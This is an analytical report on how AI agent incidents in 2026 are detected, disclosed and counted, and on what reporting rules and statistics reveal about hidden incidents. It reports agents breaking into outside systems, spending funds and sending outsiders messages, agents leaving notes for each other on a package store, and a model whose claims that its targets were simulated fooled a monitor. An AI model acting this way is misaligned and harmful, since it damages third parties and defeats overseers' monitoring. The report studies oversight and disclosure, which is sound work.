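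Reporting deadlines in aviation and nuclear power are days or weeks long. For example, a US pilot has 10 days to file a confidential report, and a US nuclear plant has 60 days to file a written report. In the wallet case, OpenAI disclosed the incident 20 days after discovering it, which would have met the nuclear deadline, but the 91 days before discovery wouldn't have counted toward that deadline.

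### Dates of the 2026 AI incidents

Developers have published exact dates for only some of their incidents. In the Medicare case, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into an Australian government statistics portal in June. According to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, Australia did not hear from OpenAI until 84 days after the intrusion, and Google confirmed a May breach by its Gemini model only about four months later. The dates for OpenAI's hospital-bed case come from Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA vulneraron sitios y gastaron fondos* (2026).

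| Case | First action | Developer noticed | Notice to those affected | Publication or confirmation | Total delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | By September | September | 7–8 months |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April, for the earliest | By 24 July | Two organisations by 30 July | 30 July | 3–4 months for the earliest |
| Google's Gemini test | May | Unclear | Unclear | About September | About 4 months |
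| OpenAI's agents on the German wiki | 24 May | Possibly 21 June | Unclear | 4 September, by outsiders | 103 days |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | June | Unclear | 84 days after the breach | By 14 October | Probably 84 days or more |
| OpenAI, hospital-bed data | 17 June | 13 August | Unclear | 15 October | 120 days |
| OpenAI, cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | 25 September | Unclear | 15 October | 111 days |
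| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | 20 July | 21 July | 10 days |

The Hugging Face breach is the exception, in large part because the victim published its own notice on 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had also reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes how the two companies found out. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July, apparently to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 20 July it asked for help revoking some exposed Hugging Face credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them, and realised that its own agents were behind the breach. If Hugging Face had noticed nothing, OpenAI would probably have taken longer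 to understand its 19 July alert.

The date of detection is open to argument. OpenAI's technical report on the attack describes an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Staff traced it to agents in a cyber test that were using the company's package store as a message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. An internal team had already seen the message board in late May. Counting from the first note on 12 May, the wider episode took about two weeks to detect if the late-May sighting counts, 46 days if detection means the June alert, and 68 days if it means the alert that finally led to the discovery. The table avoids this problem only because its intervals start at the break-in.

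In some of the other cases, OpenAI had known about the behaviour for months. Of the cases it published on 16 September, OpenAI had discovered some on 25 May, one on 9 July and one on 9 August, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. The disclosure lags were therefore 114, 69 and 38 days. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates one of the September cases to a test in October 2025, which would mean about 11 months passed between the test and disclosure. However, Forlini dates the earliest case on OpenAI's list to January 2026.

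The longer part of the delay can come before or after detection. For the earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents, most of the delay came before detection, but the hospital-bed case took 57 days to detect and another 63 to publish. The 84 days in the Medicare portal case could have passed almost entirely before OpenAI knew about the incident or almost entirely after. Australia would have a much stronger complaint if OpenAI knew for most of that time.

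### Different remedies for each lag

Developers can shorten the detection lag by reading more transcripts, and reading them sooner. OpenAI found the hospital-bed case when it reran its misalignment monitor on old training records. Forlini reports that OpenAI has since extended that monitoring to all its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic. If this works, OpenAI should now detect a similar event within days.

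Developers can also search old records only if they have kept them. Kutscher warns that the standard practice of keeping logs for 90 days leaves firms unable to trace intruders who stay for nearly 400 days. OpenAI found the wallet case on day 91, so under a 90-day policy the evidence would have been gone. Similarly, a breached organisation that keeps logs for 90 days and first hears of the breach after 84 days has six days to save the earliest evidence.

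The disclosure lag depends more on incentives and procedure. OpenAI used to collect examples of misalignment and publish them together, so a case discovered early had to wait for the others. Under its September framework, it aims to publish cases separately, even before it has fully fixed the behaviour. The wallet case still took 14 weekdays from discovery to publication, more than the 12 business days the framework allows for a case that needs a minor investigation.

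Developers disclose incidents faster where they have an established routine. When agents exploited a flaw in OpenAI's package store, OpenAI staff found the break-in on 5 July and told JFrog, which makes the software, the next day. Software companies have long had conventions for reporting security flaws to each other, but there was no equivalent for telling the owner of a small wiki that AI agents had filled it with messages.

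The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia and Cisco, has proposed measures that would address both lags. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that participating companies would have to keep detailed records of what went wrong and disclose certain mishaps involving agents. The records would make it possible to detect incidents later, and the duty to disclose would limit how long companies could wait to report them after detection.

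Some delay before publication is reasonable, because an early announcement can expose an unfixed weakness and those affected should usually hear first. The UK AI Security Institute told GitHub, a site where programmers share code, what its agents had done there before publishing its report on 4 August, according to Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures*. GitHub could then suspend the account an agent had created and help warn users.

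Speed can also reduce accuracy. Anthropic's hurried July search missed some transcripts, and the company says it gave its first account of what the models had believed too soon. But waiting for the full analysis would have delayed public disclosure of the first three incidents by more than a month. Publishing early and correcting the account later seems better, provided readers treat the first count as provisional.

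### A median of 70 days

The broadest published figure for AI is a median of 70 days from an agent's first action to disclosure. It comes from the security company Manifold Security and is reported in IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026). By 30 October 2026, Manifold's list had 59 publicly reported incidents, which happened between July 2025 and September 2026, in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-checking company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days "might as well be two years".

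Manifold sells products for securing AI agents, so it benefits if disclosure looks slow and incomplete. Its choice of cases is therefore worth checking, but the dates come from public disclosures and others can verify them. A more serious limitation is that the 70 days combine both lags. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version, so many of them probably contain too little detail to show when the company first knew.

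Most of the cases in the table above took more than 70 days to be disclosed. But they are the well-known cases, and several came from searches of old records, which tend to find old events. Manifold's list is a better basis for a general estimate, though it includes only incidents that became public.

### Correcting a recent count

If events take months to become public, a count of recent events is too low, even if all of them are eventually disclosed. Insurers have the same problem with accidents whose claims haven't arrived yet, so they add an allowance for them. Correcting the count of AI incidents requires assumptions about when the events happened and how the delays vary.

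Suppose that events happen at a steady rate and that each undisclosed event has the same chance of becoming public on any given day, however old it is. The delays then follow an exponential distribution. With a median of 70 days, the daily rate of disclosure λ is ln 2/70, or about 0.0099. An event that happened *a* days ago is public with probability 1 − e^(−λ*a*), which is 9% after 10 days, 50% after 70 and 59% after 90. Averaging over every day in the last *T* days gives

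share public = 1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*))/(λ*T*).

For the last 90 days, λ*T* is 0.891 and the visible share is 1 − 0.590/0.891, or about 34%. The estimated total is therefore about three times the visible count. If a list contains 20 events from this period, the estimate is about 59 events, 39 of which have yet to appear.

The correction shrinks as the period gets longer, because a longer period contains more old events.

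| Period counted | Share public today | Multiply the visible count by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last 30 days | 13% | 7.4 |
| Last 90 days | 34% | 3.0 |
| Last 180 days | 53% | 1.9 |
| Last 365 days | 73% | 1.4 |

A chart of incidents by the date they happened will therefore seem to show a fall in the latest months. If 30 events happen every month, the chart will show about 16, 11 and 4 for the last three. Plotting the same events by publication date can make them seem to be rising, as OpenAI's list did in the autumn.

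The multiplier depends heavily on the median delay. For the last 90 days, it is 1.7 if the median is 30 days and 4.5 if the median is 120. It also depends on how the delays are distributed. If every event took exactly 70 days to come out, only those from the first 20 days of the period would be public, or 22% instead of the 34% given by a constant daily chance of disclosure. A constant chance is a simplification, since real disclosures often arrive in batches after a search. Developers may also be disclosing events faster. If the median has fallen to 20 days since September, about 69% of the last 90 days' events are already public, and multiplying by three would give roughly twice the true number.

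AI incidents have probably not been happening at a steady rate, since companies are running more agents on longer tasks. Suppose instead that the number of events per day grows exponentially at rate *g*, and count every event so far, not only recent ones. For each event that happened today, e^(−*ga*) events happened on the day *a* days ago, and a share e^(−λ*a*) of those are still undisclosed. Adding up over all past days gives a total proportional to 1/*g*, of which a part proportional to 1/(λ + *g*) is undisclosed. The undisclosed share is *g*/(λ + *g*), which leaves

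share public = λ/(λ + *g*).

If the number of events doubles every *d* days and the median delay before disclosure is *m* days, the share of all events so far that are public is *d*/(*d* + *m*). With a median delay of 70 days, that share is 84% if events double every year and 63% if they double every 120 days. Faster growth means that more of the events are recent, so fewer have had time to become public.

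### Why the correction is probably too small

The 70-day median is too short, because Manifold could measure delays only for events that had become public. An event from 30 September 2026 could make its 30 October list only if it became public within 30 days, while an event from July 2025 had well over a year. The list therefore misses slow disclosures of recent events. If the events were spread evenly over the 15 months and the delays were exponentially distributed, a true median of about 100 days would produce a list with a median of 70. At that true median, only 26% of the last 90 days' events would be public, and the multiplier would rise from three to nearly four.

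Growth makes the bias worse. When events double every *d* days, the delays visible on an up-to-date list have a median *v*, which is shorter than the true median *m*:

1/*v* = 1/*m* + 1/*d*.

If events double every 120 days (an invented rate) and the median delay among those disclosed so far is 70 days, the true median is 168 days. Only 42% of all events are then public, rather than the 63% implied by a 70-day median, so estimating the total means multiplying the public count by 2.4 instead of 1.6. An analyst can reduce this bias by measuring delays only for events old enough that most disclosures should have arrived, such as those from 2025. But there are few such cases, and companies may have handled them differently from recent ones.

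The correction also leaves out events that nobody will ever disclose. Suppose 100 events happened in the last 90 days and 20 of them will eventually become public. At a median delay of 70 days, about seven are public now. Multiplying by three gives roughly 20, which still misses the 80 that will never become public. The ratio of hidden to public events is about 14 to 1 now and would still be 4 to 1 once all 20 were public.

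Slow disclosure and permanent secrecy look the same when an event is recent. They become easier to distinguish as a group of events ages and new disclosures stop arriving, but an event can still be disclosed many years later. Tokyo Electric disclosed its 1978 criticality only after 28 years, by which time an analyst using a delay model fitted to ordinary cases would have assumed that no such event had happened.

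## What happens to the count when reporting rules change

Some events go unreported only because of the rules in force when they happen. If a new rule makes reporting compulsory or safer, and reports jump while the underlying risk stays the same, the size of the jump indicates how many events people used to leave unreported.

Suppose air traffic controllers file 20 reports a year, then 60 a year once a new law protects them from punishment. If the number of real events hasn't changed, at least 40 a year went unreported under the old law, or two for each one reported. The true number is higher if controllers still leave some events out. For example, if the 60 reports cover only 60% of events, there are 100 events a year, so only 20% were reported under the old law and four went unreported for each one reported. In general, if reports rise by a factor of *k* while the number of events stays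 the same, at most 1/*k* of events were reported before the change.

The calculation goes wrong if real events became more common, if the new rule covers events the old one didn't, or if people start reporting things that don't qualify. Lawmakers often change what people must report when they change who must report it. If only 30 of the 60 reports would have qualified under the old law, like-for-like reports rose by a factor of 1.5, and the minimum drops from 2 unreported events for each reported one to 0.5.

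### Denmark's air traffic controllers

In 2000 the head of the Danish air traffic controllers' association went on prime-time television to explain why controllers didn't report incidents. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), controllers feared sanctions for reporting that two aircraft had come too close, especially if they were partly to blame themselves. The authorities could also release pilots' reports to the press or use them to prosecute the pilot, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

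A law that took effect in August 2001 obliges pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports to report safety occurrences, and they can be fined if they don't. A person who reports within 72 hours is immune from prosecution and discipline, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Revealing a reporter's identity is an offence.

*A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the international aviation safety specialists of GAIN Working Group E, gives figures from Naviair, Denmark's air traffic control provider. The figure for pilots comes from Denmark's own paper.

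| Reports | Year before | First year after | Rise | Unreported events for each reported one, at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All reports from controllers | 15 | 980 | 65-fold | 64 (misleading) |
| Losses of separation only | 15 | 40–50 | About threefold | 1.7–2.3 |
| Pilots' flight safety reports | Not stated | Not stated | More than 75% | 0.75 |

The counts behind the 65-fold rise cover different kinds of events. All 15 of the earlier reports seem to have concerned losses of separation, meaning aircraft closer together than the rules allow. The new law also required controllers to report runway incursions, departures from procedure, and failures of radio or surveillance equipment. Some of the 980 later reports described small deviations or technical faults that few people would have thought to report before.

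The separation losses are a fairer comparison. Reports of them rose from 15 in one year to about 45 in the next, which implies that controllers had been leaving out about two for every one they reported. With counts this small, though, the underlying rise could be anywhere from 1.7-fold to more than fivefold, allowing for chance. More traffic probably doesn't explain the rise, because air travel slumped after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a month after the law took effect.

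Denmark received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. About 24% of them, or roughly 870, concerned air traffic. Naviair's count of 980 is somewhat higher, perhaps because the two counts cover different twelve-month periods. The extra reports were useful even where they can't show how much went unreported before. Among them Denmark found many cases of "potential risk of runway incursion", which the authority and the service providers acted on.

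### Was it the immunity?

The Danish reform changed every term of the inequality that determines whether reporting is in someone's interest. Immunity made reporting less risky, and the fine increased the penalty for staying silent. Unreported mistakes were also more likely to be exposed, because pilots and controllers now had to report the same events. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller is protected only if they reported it too. Naviair also introduced electronic reporting, hired six investigators and recording specialists, and briefed controllers at length about the new law. All these changes together produced the threefold rise, and nobody can say how much immunity contributed.

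NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System can't show how protecting reporters changes the number of reports, because it has offered some protection since it began and has no earlier period for comparison. Its waiver of penalties may also do more to encourage reports of events that the authority had a fair chance of finding anyway than reports of events that only the pilot knows about. A pilot who strayed from an assigned altitude while a controller was watching has more to gain from the waiver than one whose mistake nobody saw.

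Immunity with large exceptions may not persuade people to report. New Zealand also has compulsory reporting and usually can't use the reports to prosecute, but it makes an exception if somebody caused "unnecessary danger". Its aviation authority told GAIN Working Group E that this and similar wording in the law makes many people think twice before reporting, and that only recklessness should be an offence. This was the authority's impression, and it gave no counts. Alaska Airlines' policy for staff without an aviation licence went further, allowing discipline for a "series of errors" that showed a general lack of care and defining a series as more than one. Managers could use their judgement, but somebody who had already reported one mistake had a reason not to report another.

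### More breach reports, but of what?

Breach notification laws produced similar jumps in reported cyber breaches. In an early US case, a single breach fell under two sets of rules. In 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint told about 35,000 people in California, which had a notification law, that criminals had obtained their personal records. Most other states had no such law, and the company wrote to some 110,000 people elsewhere only after a public outcry. The risk was identical in every state, so the law must explain why Californians heard first, although one company's behaviour is weak evidence of how often others stayed silent.

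The EU's 72-hour reporting rule took effect in May 2018. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, received about 3,300 breach reports in the year from April 2017 and about 14,000 in roughly the first year of the new rule, according to its review *GDPR: One year on* (2019). If the fourfold rise came entirely from fuller reporting, more than three breaches had gone unreported for each one reported before the rule.

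Much of the rise may have been over-reporting. The regulator closed more than 12,000 of the new cases that year and required the organisation to act in only about 17.5% of them. A company that has three days to decide and risks a large fine for wrongly staying silent will often report first and investigate later. Correcting for this would require knowing the same percentage for the 3,300 earlier reports. If nearly all of those had needed action, the number of serious breaches on record would have fallen.

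Relabelling can also make a count fall. Since December 2023, US securities rules have required listed companies to disclose material cyber incidents under a specific heading of a public form. Some of the first companies to use that heading said that their incident wasn't material, or that they hadn't yet decided whether it was. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, a senior official at the Securities and Exchange Commission, asked companies to put such cases under a different heading. A count of incidents under the first heading alone would then have fallen even if attacks were as frequent as before.

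A third rule, for critical infrastructure such as power and water, is too recent for a before-and-after comparison. A 2022 US law requires operators to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but only once the cyber security agency CISA has issued detailed rules. CISA published a draft in 2024 and later moved its target for the final version to May 2026. Even if CISA met that target, the rule would have produced little data by the end of 2026.

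### AI reporting rules in December 2026

AI developers face several new reporting rules, and most of them cover far fewer events than the Danish law does.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline and recipient | Near-misses | Tests and internal use | What becomes public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Death, injury or other harm from listed causes, or certain deception of the developer | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if people are in imminent danger | Only some deception | Can count, but not deception in tests designed to elicit it | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
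| New York, RAISE Act | Same definition as California | 72 hours, to the Department of Financial Services | Only some deception | As in California | Yearly reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm from a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days depending on the harm, to national authorities | No | No, the system must be on the market | No general register |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm or a serious cyber breach involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days, to the EU's AI Office | Generally no | Breaches can count | No general register |
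| US practices from NIST, NSA and CISA | A "control incident" or near-miss | None; voluntary, to centres at NIST and the NSA | Yes | Yes, they are the main subject | Developers publish where appropriate |

The two state laws cover less than press coverage suggests. In the definition that Sidhu and colleagues quote, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures somebody, while the Los Angeles Times article *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) gives "cyberattacks or unsafe behavior by autonomous AI systems" as examples of what California developers must report. If a model deceives its developer, the developer is the first to judge whether this materially increased catastrophic risk, because nobody else has the transcript.

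California's penalties reach $1 million. In the hypothetical near-miss discussed earlier, which had a 2% chance of exposure, reporting was cheaper than concealment only if the extra penalty for concealment exceeded $49 million. A $1 million penalty would therefore have changed little even if the law had covered near-misses.

An earlier version of New York's law set a much higher bar, tying safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or to $1 billion in damage, before the legislature adopted California's definition. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports, so Article 73 will produce few reports before then.

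No authority appears to have published a count of reports under any of these rules. The European Commission has confirmed that it received a report about the German wiki, which is a rare sign that anyone has filed one. California's reporting system is new, so its first yearly summary will have no earlier count to compare with. If it lists two or three incidents, that will mainly reflect how narrow the definition is.

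### "Control incidents" and their near-misses

On 16 October 2026, the US standards body NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for developers that train and test highly capable AI agents.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* defines a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of this, although an incident was imminent or reasonably foreseeable. Neither definition requires harm, and the examples include unauthorised payments and messages to outsiders. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026 would presumably qualify, although it injured nobody. The tip went unnoticed for 72 days, according to TechRadar.

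The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that CISA says the practices are aimed particularly at systems with reduced safeguards that are not yet public. Most of the known 2026 incidents happened in such systems. Developers should also keep records of "rejected actions and tool calls" where an investigation needs them. Those records are the main evidence of a near-miss that a safeguard stopped.

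The agencies count an action as a control incident only if it was "uninstructed", and they treat an agent's harmful action as instructed if an attacker prompted it by hiding instructions in a web page. This is reasonable if the aim is to study agents that go wrong by themselves, but it also lets a developer remove an event from the count by finding an outside cause. The distinction could be hard to apply to OpenAI's message board, where one agent leaves a note and another acts on it. The second agent has followed an instruction, but not from its operator and perhaps not from an "adversarial source" either.

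Any count under these definitions will start from zero and rise as developers adopt them. A reader who sees 10 reports in one quarter and 100 in the next will not know whether agents got worse or more developers started using the definitions. The definitions may also change again. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes NIST's plans to revise its main incident-response guide, possibly with a separate part for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

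### Ten incidents against the criteria

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests whether reporting criteria would catch the incidents they are meant for. The researchers wrote eight criteria for when to escalate an AI incident and applied them to ten "real and structured" cases, which covered cyber security, weapons of mass destruction, psychological harm and groups of interacting AI systems.

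The criteria worked only if someone had already defined the relevant terms and the necessary data existed. A gap in either the definitions or the data affected the final decision, however well the researchers had written the trigger. Losses early in the reporting chain have the same effect.

The reporting rules missed two kinds of harm because of weaknesses in their design. The EU AI Act and SB 53 are among the frameworks with such weaknesses, according to the study.

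When reporting rules require each incident to be assessed separately, they don't capture harm that accumulates across incidents. The agents' 17,000 posts on the German wiki illustrate this, though the example is not from the study. One post asking for an answer to a research question is trivial, so a reviewer assessing the posts one at a time could have dismissed them all.

Rules that only require reports of distinct events also miss persistent conditions. If a chatbot slightly worsens the mental health of many users over a year, there may be no single event to report. The study proposes borrowing an approach from financial services, where a firm sets a tolerance level and acts when it exceeds that level. For near-misses, a developer might have to report whenever its agents attempt more than five forbidden actions per 10,000 runs (an invented figure), even if safeguards blocked every attempt.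 Such a rule would also produce a rate, which can't be calculated from a list of incidents alone.

The ten cases show that these blind spots exist, but not what share of real incidents falls into them. The researchers also wrote the criteria they tested, so a regulator applying the actual laws might catch more or fewer incidents.

### California's count of 80

An investigation can raise the count without any change in the law. California's attorney general opened a formal inquiry into OpenAI in September 2026 and issued a subpoena later that month, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. When the state sued on 16 November, its figure was more than 80 cases, while OpenAI had published 21.

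The figure is the number of times OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents, according to the California Attorney General. No court has tested the state's account, which says that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says its figure exceeds both what OpenAI has disclosed and what outside researchers have found.

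OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over an industry-wide problem. Its spokesperson, Pusateri, pointed to the company's stronger safeguards, its new disclosure framework, and the technical and independent reports it has published since the Hugging Face attack, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said the company has worked constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to do so.

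The figure's meaning has already changed as people have repeated it. The complaint refers to losses of control during testing, but Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and Mint described it as one of at least 80 "reported cyber incidents". An agent that ignores a limit inside a sealed test may have been out of control without attacking anybody, so the 80 could include few cyber attacks or many. The TechRadar article also gives a number over 80, but that is the writer's own tally across four developers, which had disclosed roughly 30 cases. The two totals count different things, so they don't confirm each other.

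The complaint's heading cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53, the state's reporting law. If the 80 events happened in tests and hurt nobody, most of them probably fell outside SB 53's definition, and OpenAI would have had no duty under that law to report them. The subpoena seems to have produced a count that SB 53 was not written to collect, without the descriptions needed to judge how serious the events were.

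The suit could also affect how other developers behave, because the total OpenAI gave a regulator then appeared in the complaint. Some may decide that a fuller account would have served OpenAI better, since the state accuses it of stonewalling, while others may decide not to keep a total.

### A duty to report, or a confidential channel

That second reaction is a good argument for a confidential channel like aviation's. Kris Shrishak has proposed one for AI near-misses, and the October practices come close by inviting developers to share near-misses voluntarily with NIST and the NSA. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. It describes sharing as a continuous exchange in several directions for the purpose of learning, and reporting as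 formal notice to a government body about a qualifying event.

A confidential channel can accept events that no legal definition would cover, and reporters can describe their own mistakes. But developers can choose not to use it, and nobody can tell whether a developer that files few reports has had few near-misses. People outside the company may also need to know about an event, such as the owner of a system that an agent broke into, and a report that only NIST can read doesn't help them. Confidentiality would also be as hard to guarantee as in a survey of developers' staff.

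Compulsory reporting reaches developers that would not volunteer, and it can produce comparable counts if everybody uses the same definition. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected that SB 53 makes developers spend time and money on "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms", the Los Angeles Times reported. The objection is weak against SB 53, which mostly requires an incident report only after somebody has been hurt, but it would be much stronger against a duty to report every near-miss. Naviair's 980 reports came to about 160 for each of its six investigators, which is manageable. Anthropic's widest log search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and no agency could use even a thousandth of those if they arrived as separate reports.

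Denmark's system is both compulsory and confidential. It also publishes statistics without identifying anyone, so a regulator can keep reporters' identities confidential and still make the total public. Immunity doesn't have to cover every action either. The psychologist James Reason, in his foreword to GAIN Working Group E's guide, estimates that aviation organisations judge only about 10% of the actions that contribute to bad events to be culpable. If AI is similar, a regulator could protect most reporters and still punish the reckless.

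The Danish immunity protects individuals, though, and AI incidents usually reflect company decisions. An air traffic controller who loses track of two aircraft has made a slip, whereas a developer that runs a dangerous test with an open internet connection may have skipped checks to save money. If the developer could avoid all penalties by filing a report within 72 hours, it would have less reason to check the next time. A version for AI could protect the engineer who reports and leave the company liable for damage to outsiders. The company would then still have a motive to discourage the engineer from reporting, so the protection would have to cover retaliation by employers as well as prosecution. SB 53 strengthens whistleblower protection for employees who report violations, but an engineer who reports a near-miss that broke no rule might not qualify.

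Such a system would probably need two tiers. Developers would report serious control incidents individually, whether or not anybody was hurt, and report blocked attempts as totals, with the number of runs and a random sample of transcripts. The regulator should also keep a separate count under the previous definition. Denmark's figures can be used to assess earlier under-reporting only because Naviair could still separate the 40 to 50 separation losses from the other reports.

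## Estimating how many AI incidents are hidden

Public lists of AI incidents don't show how many events they leave out. A developer with stored transcripts can estimate that number by correcting a monitor's count for errors, reading a random sample of them, or comparing two separate searches. The arithmetic is simple, but each method depends on an assumption that may not hold for AI.

Lists of AI agent incidents differ even in how many public incidents they include. Manifold's list had 59 entries at the end of October 2026, according to IT Brew, and METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has 44. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Its researchers verified 244 of them but had to correct 76, usually because of a wrong number, date or model name.

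Definitions account for some of the difference. METR includes only cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) also counts attempts, which would bring in many near-misses, but it requires a report from a developer, evaluator or public body. METR also left out cases it knew about. It took 18 of its 44 incidents from its own tests, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. It left out more than four of these solutions for each one it included.

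*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) warns that its counts depend on who publishes, and that people seldom report cases where a safeguard worked. Even with a complete list of incidents, we could not calculate an incident rate without knowing the total number of agent runs. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that this gap could also undermine the new reporting laws.

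### Correcting a monitor's count

Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 events, and staff who check a random sample find that 60% are genuine. This percentage is the monitor's precision. Its recall is the share of all genuine events that it flags. If recall is 40%, the 600 genuine flags are 40% of the total, so

total = flags × precision ÷ recall = 1,000 × 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1,500.

The monitor missed 900 events. (If several flags can come from the same event, staff have to merge them first.)

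Precision is easy to measure because staff only have to read a sample of the flags. To measure recall, they need genuine events found without the monitor. Developers usually test a monitor on incidents they already know about, and the estimate is unreliable if unknown incidents differ from these. If recall for all genuine events is really 10%, the total in this example is 6,000.

Anthropic found such a difference between two of its own models. Its offline monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during that model's attack, but only about 1% of Mythos 5's, because the monitor accepted Mythos 5's written claims that the targets were simulated. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning, leaving only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions. These are shares of actions, not of incidents, but they suggest that recall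 measured on one model could be badly wrong for the next.

Some behaviour falls outside what a monitor's rules can describe. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) introduced faults into agents' work and used fixed rules to detect how the agents responded. The rules could not represent one response, "quiet replacement", which made up between 10% and 85% of the classifiable fault events. Measuring recall only on the responses the rules covered would have made the detector look much better than it was.

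### When a random audit finds nothing

A developer can have people read randomly chosen transcripts instead of relying on a monitor. Suppose they read 10,000 out of 10 million and find no incidents. If a share *p* of all transcripts contain an incident, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which is 5% when *p* is about 3 in 10,000. So at 95% confidence, as many as 3,000 of the 10 million transcripts could contain an incident. In general, if people read *n* transcripts and find no incidents, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*.

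Kolomiiets carried out a real audit of this kind on a collection of aviation records. Software had automatically merged 3,441 pairs of records that seemed to describe the same event. A check of 60 randomly chosen pairs found no mistakes, but the upper limit was still 6.0%, or 205 wrong merges. (Kolomiiets used a slightly stricter method. The 3/*n* rule gives 5%, or 172.)

An audit result is hard to interpret without the sample size. METR (2026) announced in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. The announcement doesn't include the number of transcripts scanned or the scan's recall, so readers can't calculate an upper limit on how often such hacking occurred. METR promised a more detailed update.

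Random audits work best for common failures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether staff understand the research that AI systems help produce. If a quarter of the work would fail such a check, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If failures occurred at the rate found in Anthropic's July search, about one run in 23,500, auditors would need to check about 108,000 random transcripts from a large archive to have the same chance.

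The 3/*n* rule assumes that readers recognise every incident in the sample. If they miss half, the upper limit doubles to 6,000 transcripts. The rule also assumes that auditors choose transcripts individually. If they instead choose 100 test environments and read 100 transcripts from each, and a faulty environment affects every run in it, the sample is equivalent to 100 independent transcripts rather than 10,000. The upper limit then rises from 3,000 transcripts to 300,000. This matters because one misconfigured environment can cause several incidents, as it did at Anthropic.

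Auditors can concentrate on risky transcripts and still estimate a total, as long as they fix the sampling rates in advance. For example, they might read 10% of the transcripts from cyber tests and 0.1% of the rest. Each incident found in the first group counts as 10, and each in the second as 1,000. If they find five in the first group and one in the second, the estimate is 1,050 incidents. That estimate would be very uncertain, because 1,000 of the 1,050 come from a single transcript.

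### Comparing two lists

The overlap between two searches for incidents can show how many both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. For example, they mark and release some fish, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose list A has 30 incidents, list B has 20, and 10 are on both. List A therefore includes half of the incidents on list B. If B is a fair sample of all incidents, A should also include half of all incidents, so the total is 60. With *a* incidents on the first list, *b* on the second and *m* on both, *a*/*N* = *m*/*b*, which gives

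*N* = *a* × *b* ÷ *m*.

The two lists contain 40 different incidents between them, which leaves 20 that neither search found.

Anthropic's July search found three incidents, and its widest search found those three and one more. The formula can't show whether both searches missed any incidents, because its estimate always equals the length of the second list when that list includes everything on the first. Here it gives 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4, and the usual correction for small samples also gives four.

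Three matches would be weak evidence even if the searches had been independent. A search that finds only 37% of incidents has a 5% chance of finding any particular three. If such a search found four incidents, the estimated total would be about 11.

The searches weren't independent, either. Both relied on AI to look for evidence of internet access, so they would miss the same kinds of incident. Anthropic also knew about all four incidents before it ran the widest search, so it could have noticed and fixed a scan that missed one of them, but it couldn't do this for incidents it didn't know about.

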